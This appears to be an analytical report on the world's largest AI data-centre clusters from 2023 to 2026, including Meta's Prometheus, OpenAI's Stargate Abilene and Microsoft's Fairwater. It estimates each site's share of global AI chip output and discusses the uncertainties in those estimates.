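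In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, a cluster "bigger than anything" he had seen elsewhere, according to TweakTown's *Meta using over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs for Llama 4*. The cluster may still have been unfinished, since TweakTown's *Meta nearly finished with 100,000+ NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster* relays a report by The Information that Meta would complete it in October or November.

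Meta has since confirmed the cluster's existence and put its size at 129,000 H100s. To make room for it, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres that had been running its ordinary services. Citing a talk by Meta vice-president Yee Jiun Song, Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) reports that this involved digging new fibre trenches, quadrupling the network capacity and designing robots to move the racks. Meta's accounts don't name the location, and The Information placed it only "somewhere" in the United States.

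There is also good evidence that the five buildings worked as a single cluster. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta engineers, reports that Llama 4 training began on 32,000 GPUs and grew to about 100,000 in the same job, with some GPUs up to 3 km apart. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Meta wrote for the cluster and reports that it made training jobs start up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs.

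The exact number of chips is less certain. According to ZenML, the cluster had 38 network zones, while each of the 2023 clusters had eight. If the zones were the same size, the larger cluster would have had about 117,000 GPUs. Either the newer zones were bigger or Meta added chips later. With 117,000 GPUs, its share in December 2024 would be 3.0% instead of 3.3%.

Meta chose RoCE for the whole cluster. Si and colleagues found that a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one between GPUs in the same rack. The GPUs could also send 2.8 times as much data as the links between buildings could carry, an improvement on the ratio of 7 between zones in the Llama 3 network.

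Song said the cluster was the world's largest when it launched. This is plausible, but only for a short period, because Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 chips by February 2025. Meta could have led only if its cluster had well over 100,000 chips before then, and no source gives the date when it reached that size. Zuckerberg's statement could refer to the planned size, and the training job started on far fewer chips.

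Epoch AI's list of record holders doesn't include the 129,000-chip cluster, and none of the Meta sites in its June 2026 data had chips running before October 2025. But Epoch AI says the list is probably missing at least one entry, and this cluster is a good candidate. If all its chips were running on 31 December 2024, the calendar-year share for 2024 would be 2.4% instead of the 1.9% based on Colossus 1.

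### Prometheus and its lost records

Prometheus is in New Albany, Ohio. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed it as the largest known site from 27 February to 23 March, with about 490,000 H100e, and again from 28 May, with about 760,000. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, last updated on 2 October 2026, gives much lower figures for both periods. The table, in thousands of H100e, compares both sets of figures with Epoch AI's current figures for the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle.

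| Date | Prometheus, June 2026 version | Prometheus, October 2026 version | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2026 | 410 | 419 | 471 |
| 27 February 2026 | 490 | 419 | 471 |
| 28 May 2026 | 760 | 419 | 686 |
| Late August 2026 | 840 (forecast) | 536 | 686 |
| 30 November 2026 | 1,000 (forecast) | 770 | 818 |

In the October version, Prometheus was never larger than New Carlisle. Its trailing share was 3.0% in late February instead of 3.5%, and 2.5% in late May instead of 4.5%. The difference between the two sites in February was 11%, well within the margin of error, so Prometheus may have been larger then, but it is much less likely to have been larger in May.

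Epoch AI doesn't explain the revision, but its notes suggest that it had counted some buildings too early. Many of the site's chips are in large weatherproof tents. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* estimates that the tents halved the construction time from the two to three years that the first five buildings took. But Meta was still waiting for new gas power plants next to the tents to supply them with electricity. Five tents in the north of the site had roofs by January 2026 but still lacked their main power supply at the end of August.

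The August estimate rests on unusually direct evidence. Infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents, and about 69% of the neighbouring power plant's capacity appeared to be running. Epoch AI concluded that those four tents were operating and the other two were not. Each tent adds about 29,000 H100e, which is more than an entire Meta cluster had in 2023.

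The November figure is less certain because Epoch AI inferred it in early October from the power plants' schedules and from drone images that showed turbines installed but not yet running at the northern plant. Epoch AI used the resulting 770,000 H100e in its late-November ranking, which puts Prometheus fourth in the world. If the northern plant is late, the site has only about 595,000 H100e and its share is 2.3%.

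Meta describes Prometheus as a 1 GW cluster. Epoch AI's November estimate is 676 MW of IT power, which would mean 0.8 to 0.95 GW with cooling and other overhead. Epoch expects the site to grow to the equivalent of 1.16 million H100s by July 2028.

Meta is also building a larger site, Hyperion, in Holly Ridge, Louisiana. It expects to start using the site in 2028 and eventually expand it to 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists no chips in operation there in November 2026, and projects 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later.

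### Where one site ends

The size of Prometheus can depend a lot on where one draws its boundary, because the site runs the full length of a business park and combines ordinary data-centre buildings, tents and space that Meta rents from other companies. The table groups Epoch AI's figures by stage of construction.

| Part of the site | H100e | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1–6, at least one of them owned by QTS | 419,000 | by January 2026 |
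| Twelve tents | 351,000 | August to November 2026 |
| Three buildings rented from Vantage | 219,000 | expected in 2027 |
| Six more tents | 175,000 | expected in July 2028 |

Epoch AI counts all of these as one site because they are close together and Meta owns the chips in them. It would also group nearby buildings that share an operator, so a building that QTS owns could belong both to Prometheus and to a QTS site if QTS had other AI customers nearby. Leaving out the QTS building would lower the November share from 3.0% to about 2.7%. Excluding rented space will make a larger difference once the Vantage buildings open.

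Distance alone would be a poor way to set the cluster's boundary, because other companies have data centres nearby. While looking for parts of Prometheus, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same area. Google also has a New Albany site, with about 210,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data. Adding only Google's chips to Meta's would give 980,000 H100e and a share of 3.8%, but there is no reason to think the two companies would train a model together.

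One could instead count all the chips on the same network. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of switches that joins the networks of separate buildings and can also connect whole regions. Each pair of regions can exchange 16 to 48 petabits per second. The GPUs in a typical building network can send about 4.5 times as much data as its connection to this layer can carry, a higher ratio than between the Llama 4 buildings. Training across this layer is possible, but Meta has to arrange the work so that distant GPUs exchange less data.

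By this measure, the cluster could become larger than the New Albany site. According to ZenML, Meta plans for Prometheus to cover an entire metropolitan area, and training could span more than 100 km. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometres apart. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, such a cluster would count as several sites.

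Meta may also currently use only part of the site as one cluster. In February 2026 it wrote that Prometheus would connect "tens of thousands of GPUs", whereas Epoch AI's figure for that month is equivalent to about 166,000 B300s. Meta's wording may just be loose, since it calls Prometheus a single cluster elsewhere.

### How Meta divides its chips

Meta's largest cluster has always held a minority of its chips. In March 2024 Meta said it was aiming for 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a fleet equivalent to nearly 600,000. If it met that target, its fleet equalled 15% of trailing output in December 2024, while the Llama 4 cluster equalled 3.3%. The cluster held about 37% of the planned H100s and a little over a fifth of the fleet's total capacity. At least 420,000 H100e were outside both this cluster and the two older ones.

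Meta may have reached the target later than planned. Converge Digest's *HOTI25 Meta Highlights 600K GPUs, Custom Chips, Next-Gen Fabrics* reports that in August 2025 a Meta researcher still described the fleet as exceeding 600,000 H100-equivalents. If the fleet was below the target at the end of 2024, the Llama 4 cluster made up a larger share of it.

Meta doesn't publish a breakdown, but many of the other chips are clearly used for the recommendation systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Meta built its first AI clusters, of 4,000 GPUs each, to train these systems, and in 2022 a typical training job used only 128 GPUs. A company can spread jobs of that size over many buildings without losing much speed, whereas a large language model needs its chips close together. Meta also uses its own MTIA chips, mainly for advertising, but the shares and fleet figures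 here don't include them.

Moving chips from one purpose to the other isn't easy. Meta says it deploys five or six types of hardware a year and that this variety makes it hard to shift work between machines, which leaves some underused. Another obstacle is getting enough power and space in one place, which for the Llama 4 cluster required Meta to clear five working data centres.

By late 2026 Meta also had several smaller sites that would have been at or near the record size two years earlier. The figures for Aiken and Los Lunas come from Epoch AI's updates in October and November 2026. The other four figures come from its June data and may be too high, because they include forecasts and Epoch AI has since cut its June figures for Prometheus.

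| Smaller Meta site | H100e |
|---|---|
| Temple | 210,000 |
| Jeffersonville | 200,000 |
| Rosemount | 200,000 |
| Kuna | 170,000 |
| Aiken | 147,000 |
| Los Lunas | 134,000 |

Together these six sites have about 1.06 million H100e, more than Prometheus. Most of their chips probably started running after August 2025, so the older fleet of 600,000 H100e is counted separately. Adding that fleet and Prometheus brings the total to about 2.4 million H100e. Prometheus would hold roughly a third of this, or less if Meta has other large sites that Epoch AI hasn't found.

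Another Meta site could soon be much larger. In October 2026, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the owner of the chips planned for a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch expects the campus to reach 2.25 million H100e.

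## OpenAI's sites: Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater

OpenAI rents its computing power from more than one company. Its largest site, Stargate Abilene in Texas, had up to 3.9% of trailing output in November 2026 but has never been the largest known site. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, which OpenAI probably also uses, was the largest known site in late 2025, with about 3.4%.

### What Stargate planned and what is running

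Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to spend $500 billion on data centres with about 10 GW of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites in April 2026, with over 9 GW planned by 2029. It put their eventual capacity at about 20 million H100e, although its figures for the individual sites add up to about 18 million.

Abilene was the only one of the seven sites with chips running at the time. Once complete, it should use about 1.2 GW including cooling, or an eighth of the power planned for all seven. It will have only about 6% of the planned computing capacity, because the later sites should get newer chips that do more computing per megawatt.

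Reports sometimes confuse the Stargate programme with the Abilene site. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) describes Abilene as operational and able to deliver 5.5 GW. That is nearly forty times the power the one working building could have used, and more than four times the capacity of the finished campus.

The next table gives the record from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with trailing shares calculated as for the other sites.

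| Date | Buildings running | H100e | IT power | Trailing output (million H100e) | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 9.03 | 1.4% |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 11.56 | 2.2% |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 16.99 | 3.0% |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 20.94 | 3.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 25.85 | 3.9% |

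The site grew eightfold in thirteen months while the world's trailing yearly AI chip output nearly tripled, so the site's share of that output also nearly tripled. The rise wasn't steady, and in April 2026, with two buildings running, the share was down to 1.5%.

The size of each building is well established because Crusoe, the developer, disclosed that each holds 50,000 Blackwell chips. The opening dates are less certain. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI thought that four buildings were running, but Oracle implied in a post on 22 April that only 200 MW was in operation. Epoch AI then moved the opening dates of the third and fourth buildings to late May, which halved the site's share for April.

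The September figure is the firmest. An Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready to use.

The November figure is an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 seemed to need about seven more months after that. But on 23 November, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", which suggests some of it wasn't yet running. With only six buildings, Abilene would have 3.0% of trailing output and would rank fifth in the world, just behind Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, instead of second.

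Oracle also says that OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model at Abilene, so at least part of the campus has worked as a training cluster.

### Microsoft's campus next door

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the expansion project, next to OpenAI's site (Fortune, 2026). Crusoe, which is developing both sites, expects to supply power to Microsoft's first building in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026).

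Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner and likely user of the future chips. It projects 738,000 H100e in September 2027 and 1.48 million two months later, all from Nvidia's Rubin chips. None of this capacity belongs in OpenAI's total, even though older descriptions of Stargate include the land.

Whether the two campuses are separate sites is less clear, because Crusoe develops both, and under Epoch AI's definition a shared operator can be enough to make them one site. But Epoch AI lists them separately, which makes sense for measuring clusters because the chips belong to different companies, Oracle and Microsoft, and have mostly different users.

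### Dividing planned chips by present output

Large announced sites can make the share seem about to rise sharply. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at that site in the last quarter of 2028. Dividing this by trailing output in November 2026, about two years earlier, gives 20%, more than three times the share of Colossus 2.

That calculation compares chips from 2028 with sales from 2025 and 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, trailing output will be about 161 million H100e by late 2028, and the site's share will be 3.2%. Measured against output for calendar year 2028, the share will be 2.5%.

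The same correction applies to the other large sites linked to OpenAI or Microsoft. The planned sizes in the table come from the pages already named and from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

| Planned site | H100e when complete | Expected completion | Divided by trailing output in November 2026 | Divided by projected trailing output at completion |
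|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Abilene campus | 1.48 million | November 2027 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 million | May 2028 | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | 2.50 million | late 2028 | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 3.62 million | late 2028 | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Stargate New Mexico | 5.10 million | late 2028 | 19.7% | 3.2% |

Dividing a planned site's capacity by current yearly chip output, instead of output in the year the site opens, overstates its share by a factor of 2.5 if the site is one year away and about 6 if it is two years away. For the whole Stargate programme, this error gives 70% of a year's output instead of about 11%, which is spread over seven sites.

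The corrected figures depend on the growth rate. The New Mexico site's share of trailing output at completion would be 4.9% if output grew 2.0-fold a year from now on, and 1.8% if it grew 3.3-fold. Growth of 2.5-fold seems a reasonable middle case, since Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025. The 20% figure is too high on any plausible assumption, because the site's share would be 14.5% even if quarterly sales never rose above their level in the third quarter of 2026.

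In late September 2025, the full planned Abilene campus would have equaled 11% of the world's trailing yearly AI chip output. Its actual share was 1.4% then, and about 3.9% when it approached its full size.

Delays reduce a site's share for the same reason. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to reach about 5 million H100e by September 2027, which would be 9.7% of projected trailing output for that month. It now expects 4.5 million in May 2028, or 4.4%. Most of the drop in share comes from the eight-month delay, during which trailing output should double.

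The New Mexico site may be delayed. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reports energy delays there, a week after Epoch AI last updated its projection. If the site opened a year late at the same size, its share would fall from 3.2% to 1.3%. Oracle might use the extra time to install better chips, which would offset part of the fall.

Converting a site's planned power into chips can lead to a similar mistake. At Abilene's 1,240 H100e per megawatt, the New Mexico site's 1,750 MW would support about 2.2 million H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's projection, which assumes more efficient chips. Dividing 2.2 million by world output in 2028 would make the site's share much too low. The calculation has to use both the chips and the world output of the year the site is completed.

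Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a single lease as large as the original Stargate target. If the campus had as much computing capacity per gigawatt as the New Mexico site, it would hold about 23 million H100e, or 90% of present trailing output. But a campus of that size would probably open in stages over several years, so its share can't be estimated until each stage has a date.

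Plans can also be too small. According to Data Center Dynamics, an early plan for Abilene called for 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. The eight buildings have room for 400,000 chips, which is about six times as many, or about three times if each GB200 in the plan meant a board with two chips.

### Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, are running, although Wisconsin has only its first building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* says the Atlanta site probably provides training capacity for OpenAI, and names OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users. It makes the same guess about the Wisconsin site.

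Atlanta probably became the largest known site on 14 October 2025. Epoch AI first estimated its capacity at about 370,000 H100e, or 3.2% of trailing output, and later raised this to 388,000, or 3.4%. The next largest site, New Carlisle, had about 300,000 H100e at the time. Atlanta's lead of nearly 30% is roughly as large as Epoch AI's typical error for a record-holding site, so the ranking is uncertain.

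New Carlisle became the largest site again on 23 December, eight days before the end of the year. If its new buildings opened slightly later than Epoch AI estimates, Atlanta was still the largest site on 31 December, and the calendar-year share for 2025 is 2.8% instead of 3.3%.

Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta doubled to 769,000 H100e around 14 June 2026, when its third and fourth buildings opened. In Epoch AI's current figures, this made it the world's largest site again, with 4.5% of trailing output, until Colossus 2 passed it on 15 June. Both dates are estimates, so Atlanta may have led for a few weeks or not at all.

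The first Wisconsin building, with 446,000 H100e, began operating on 16 April 2026, according to the date Microsoft gave. Its capacity equaled 2.6% of the world's AI chip output over the previous year at that point, and 1.7% in November. Epoch AI expects a second building to double the site's computing capacity in February 2027 and nine more to open around May 2028.

### Training one model at both sites

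Microsoft presents the Fairwater sites as parts of one machine. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects them directly and will eventually reach other sites across the United States. Converge Digest reports that each site uses a single "flat" network that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company also packs the chips densely into two-storey buildings, because the time light takes to cross a large cluster is enough to slow the work down.

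The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are about 1,070 km apart in a straight line. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a message between them takes at least 5 milliseconds each way, compared with about 0.015 milliseconds over the 3 km that separated some of the GPUs in Meta's Llama 4 cluster.

How much this delay matters depends on how Microsoft divides the work. The simplest method is to put a full copy of the model at each site and give each copy half of every batch of training data. Each site calculates how its half would adjust the model, then the sites exchange results and both apply the combined adjustment. They need to exchange results only once per step, and a step in a large run often takes several seconds, so a delay of 5 or 10 milliseconds hardly slows it.

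Splitting a single copy of the model between the sites would work much worse. When chips share the calculations within each layer, they exchange results several times per layer. A model with 100 layers could need 400 exchanges in each step, which would add two seconds to the step at 5 milliseconds per exchange. Developers therefore keep this work among chips that are close together, usually in the same rack.

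Bandwidth is a separate limit, and the more serious one for the first method. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes 16 bits, each site has to send 16 trillion bits to the other at each step. This would take 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second, probably longer than the calculations themselves, and 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits per second. Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, but the copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

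Microsoft may run some jobs within a single site rather than across both. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, the network separates traffic within racks, within sites and between sites, and Microsoft assigns work according to the delay and bandwidth each phase needs. One site could, for example, generate synthetic training data while the other trains the model on it, so the two sites would not have to exchange results after every training step.

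In late 2025, when Microsoft announced its design for training across the two sites, Wisconsin had no chips in operation, so nobody could yet have trained a model on both. The best evidence that the method works comes from Google, which has spread single training runs across several campuses. Meta has shown that about 100,000 GPUs can work on one job, but those GPUs were all within a few kilometres of each other. Microsoft can very likely train across its sites, but it is unclear how much speed it would lose.

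If the two Fairwater sites did count as one cluster, its size would be as follows.

| Date | Atlanta (thousand H100e) | Wisconsin (thousand H100e) | Larger site's trailing share | Combined trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | 388 | 0 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 16 April 2026 | 388 | 446 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 14 June 2026 | 769 | 446 | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| 1 July 2026 | 769 | 446 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
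| 30 November 2026 | 769 | 446 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The combined cluster would have been larger than any single site from mid-April until Colossus 2 expanded in November. Its 7.2% share in June would also be the highest of any cluster since 2023, though it would last only two weeks, until the second quarter's sales enter the trailing year.

These figures can't simply replace the single-site figures in the record, because a consistent comparison that combines the Fairwater sites would also have to combine those of Amazon's Project Rainier and Google's campuses. Google's combined cluster might well be the largest.

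### How much OpenAI could bring to one run

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* names Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as the main companies renting computing capacity to OpenAI in 2026. At the end of 2025, Abilene had only about 15% of the 1.7 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using. OpenAI's largest site is therefore a weaker indicator of its total computing capacity than Colossus 2 is of SpaceXAI's.

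The next table shows some ways of combining the sites in November 2026, assuming all eight Abilene buildings were running. The last row adds two older Microsoft sites, Goodyear and Project Osmium, which together had about 360,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data.

| Sites | Landlords | H100e | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Oracle | 1.02 million | 3.9% |
| Both Fairwater sites | Microsoft | 1.22 million | 4.7% |
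| Abilene and both Fairwater sites | Oracle and Microsoft | 2.23 million | 8.6% |
| All of these, plus Goodyear and Osmium | Oracle and Microsoft | 2.59 million | 10.0% |

All the rows except the first are upper limits, because Microsoft probably keeps part of the Fairwater sites and Goodyear for its own use. The last two rows would also require a fast link between the two landlords' sites, but the network Microsoft describes joins its own sites. The second row is more realistic, but its share is less than a percentage point higher than that of Abilene alone. OpenAI could use more computing power for one training run than its largest site provides, but probably not two or three times as much at present.

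That could change when Oracle opens the Shackelford campus, 20 km from Abilene. That is too far to count as the same site under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, but light covers the distance in about 0.1 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth of the time it needs between the Fairwater sites. The two campuses also have the same chip owner and tenant. In November, Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Rubin chips at Shackelford within weeks. Epoch AI estimated in June that the campus's first stage would have about 310,000 H100e in January 2027. Together with a complete Abilene, that would give OpenAI 1.33 million H100e within 20 km, or about 4.1% of projected trailing output, compared with 3.1% for Abilene alone.

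## Has the largest site's share risen, held steady or fallen

The largest site's share has probably risen, from about 3% of trailing output in late 2024 and 2025 to about 5% in 2026, but the estimates are too rough to rule out a steady share. The share is likely to fall in 2027, because no site now under construction should become much larger than Colossus 2 before the last quarter of that year.

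### Every record holder since 2023

The table uses the current estimate for each site. It leaves out two records that Epoch AI gave Meta's Prometheus site in June 2026, because later revisions removed both.

| Date | Largest known site | H100e | Trailing output (million H100e) | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | uncertain | about 25,000 | 0.85 | 3.0% |
| 11 August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 2.97 | 2.7% |
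| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.97 | 3.4% |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 7.10 | 4.2% |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 11.56 | 3.4% |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 11.56 | 4.1% |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 14.11 | 4.9% |
| 14 June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 16.99 | 4.5% |
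| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 16.99 | 6.5% |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 25.85 | 5.7% |

These shares are higher than the largest site's share on a typical day. A site enters the table on the day it sets a record, and its share then shrinks until it expands or another site overtakes it. Five of the dates since August 2024 also fall in the last three weeks of a quarter, when the trailing-year figure is almost three months out of date.

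Measuring the share on fixed dates avoids both problems. On the first day of each quarter of 2025, the largest site's share was 1.9%, 2.8%, 3.3% and 2.6%, an average of 2.7%. On the same dates in 2026, it was 3.3%, 4.0%, 5.3% and 4.3%, an average of 4.2%.

The apparent dip between July and October 2026 may not have happened. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e in late November, then raised the figure to 1,475,000 within a few days. SpaceXAI can't have started that many chips so quickly, so some were probably running earlier. If Elon Musk was right that 550,000 chips were running in late September, the share on 1 October was 5.4% instead of 4.3%.

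### The calendar-year shares

The next table gives the calendar-year share and the trailing share for the same site on 31 December. The last row assumes that Colossus 2 doesn't grow in December and that output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Largest site on 31 December | Output in the year (million H100e) | Calendar-year share | Trailing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | uncertain, about 25,000 H100e | 1.29 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
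| 2024 | Colossus 1 | 5.31 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | New Carlisle | 14.1 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 2026 | Colossus 2 | 32.5 | 4.5% | 5.7% |

The calendar-year share is lower than the trailing share because its year ends three months later and output has been growing. It was about a third lower in 2023 but about a fifth lower in 2025, because output growth had slowed. The calendar-year share therefore rose faster, by about 70% from 2023 to 2025, compared with less than 40% for the trailing share.

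The trend depends most on the 2024 value. If xAI had finished doubling Colossus 1 by the end of November 2024, instead of in February 2025, the shares for 2023 to 2026 would be 1.9%, 3.8%, 3.3% and 4.5%, and most of the rise would have come in 2024.

### Comparing the growth rates

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the record holders from August 2024 to May 2026 and found that the record for the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year. It estimates that AI chip output has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At these rates, the largest site's share would grow about 1.3-fold a year, rising from 3% to a little over 5% in two years.

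To see how much errors in the site data could affect the trend, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly changed the sites' capacities and opening dates by amounts typical of errors in the data, then reselected the record holders and refitted the trend. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. With chip output growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest site's share would be multiplied by between 0.9 and 2.0 each year, a range that includes no change.

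Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. If one takes it at face value anyway and assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the record grew more slowly than output in about one simulation in ten. Trailing output grew about 2.7-fold a year over this period, because the earliest windows still contained part of the 2023 surge. The trailing share therefore grew about 1.2-fold a year, and in about one simulation in six it did not rise.

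The fitted trend included the two Prometheus records that no longer stand. Refitting it to the ten records since August 2024 in the first table gives growth of 3.4 times a year. Trailing output grew about 2.6 times a year over the same period, so the share again grew about 1.3 times a year.

Ten points is a small sample for such a fit. (Epoch AI also mentions ten observations, although its published table lists nine.) The points also aren't fully independent, because they come from only five sites and a mistake about one site can affect several of them. For example, if New Carlisle's buildings hold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, three of the ten points are too high.

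The measured growth rate also depends on the dates chosen. Epoch AI starts its trend at the launch of Colossus 1, when it says the AI investment boom began to deliver finished data centres. That is a reasonable choice, but growth looks slower if the period starts just after a new record holder opens, and faster if it ends then. The trailing share rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, or about 1.1-fold a year, between Colossus 1's opening in September 2024 and just before the Colossus 2 update in November 2026. It rose from 1.9% to 5.7%, or about 1.8-fold a year, between the low point on 1 January 2025 and just after the update.

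Whether the share has risen since the end of 2023 depends on how large the largest cluster was then. If it was 25,000 H100e, the share has almost doubled, from 3.0% to 5.7%. If it was 50,000, the upper limit for that date, the share hasn't risen.

The opening dates are typically off by up to three months. Quarterly chip output grows by about 25% in that time, so these errors matter almost as much as errors in the sites' sizes.

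The largest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high. This bias probably matters more now than in 2024, because more sites are close to the record. Prometheus, for example, appeared to lead twice in 2026 until better evidence lowered its figures. The bias could make the largest site's share appear to rise slightly even if the true share was constant. It should matter less for Colossus 1 and for Colossus 2 in June 2026, because their owner disclosed how many chips it had or planned to add.

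A missing site would make the share too low. Epoch AI focuses on the United States and says it may have missed a large facility elsewhere. But it also says its coverage grew from 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 to 44% in September, and none of the five largest sites in its late-November ranking was new to the database. If many very large sites were missing, Epoch AI would probably have found at least one during this expansion.

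The trend is flatter over a longer period. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, while the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year. At these rates, the largest system's share of all installed chips grew by about 9% a year, or roughly 60% over the whole period. The faster rise since 2024 could be a lasting change or the result of a few unusually large projects arriving close together.

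### Other denominators

The next table repeats the calculation with other measures of output. It compares 1 January 2025 with 1 January 2026 because Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table covers nearly all of 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e, all designers | 1.9% (Colossus 1) | 3.3% (New Carlisle) | 1.8-fold |
| H100e, Nvidia chips only | 3.0% (Colossus 1) | 4.4% (Fairwater Atlanta) | 1.5-fold |
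| Number of chips, all designers | 1.2% (Colossus 1) | 6.7% (New Carlisle) | 5.7-fold |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.8% (Colossus 1) | 4.5% (New Carlisle) | 2.6-fold |

The share rises on all four measures, but this is weaker evidence of a rise than it seems, because all four start from the same low point, six weeks before Colossus 1 doubled in size, and three compare the same two sites.

If the largest cluster at the end of 2023 had 25,000 H100s, the largest Nvidia site's share of Nvidia's yearly output rose from 2.3% to 3.0% during 2024. The largest site's share of all output stayed at 1.9% over the same period. Part of the difference arises because the sales table adds three more designers in 2024, which makes total output appear to grow faster than it did. The Nvidia-only measure excludes New Carlisle, which uses Trainium2s, but Nvidia's sales are the best documented and the records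 go back before 2024.

The January release has no Nvidia figures for 2026. If Nvidia kept its 2025 market share of 62%, Colossus 2 equalled about 8.6% of Nvidia's trailing output on 1 July 2026 and 9.2% in late November. Colossus 1 equalled 4.9% when it opened.

Counting chips instead of computing capacity greatly exaggerates the rise in the largest site's share. New Carlisle had seven times as many chips as Colossus 1, but each had only two-thirds of the capacity of an H100. Chip designers sold only about 26% more chips in 2025 than in 2024, and most of the growth in output came from a doubling of the average chip's capacity.

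The January 2025 count may also be for the wrong site. Google's Papillion site had less computing capacity than Colossus 1, but it may have held 172,000 to 400,000 chips, depending on the type of TPU. That would be 2.0% to 4.7% of all chips sold in 2024, and the share's increase in 2025 could be as small as 1.4-fold.

New Carlisle's less efficient chips inflate its share as measured by power. Growth rates give a better comparison because they don't depend on just two sites. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The combined rated power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 2.0-fold a year from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Measured by power, the largest site's share therefore grew a little over 1.1-fold a year, more slowly than by computing capacity.

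IT power includes servers, networks and storage, while rated power covers only the chips. Dividing a site's IT power directly by the rated power of all chips sold would greatly overstate its share. For Colossus 1 in September 2024, this would give 5.9% instead of 3.0%.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

A site can hold a large share of its designer's chips even when it is very small compared with the world's output. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has had about 81,000 H100e since August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That was about 0.4% of the world's trailing output. In early November, Epoch AI put the site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but this fell to 5.5% after Colossus 2 expanded.

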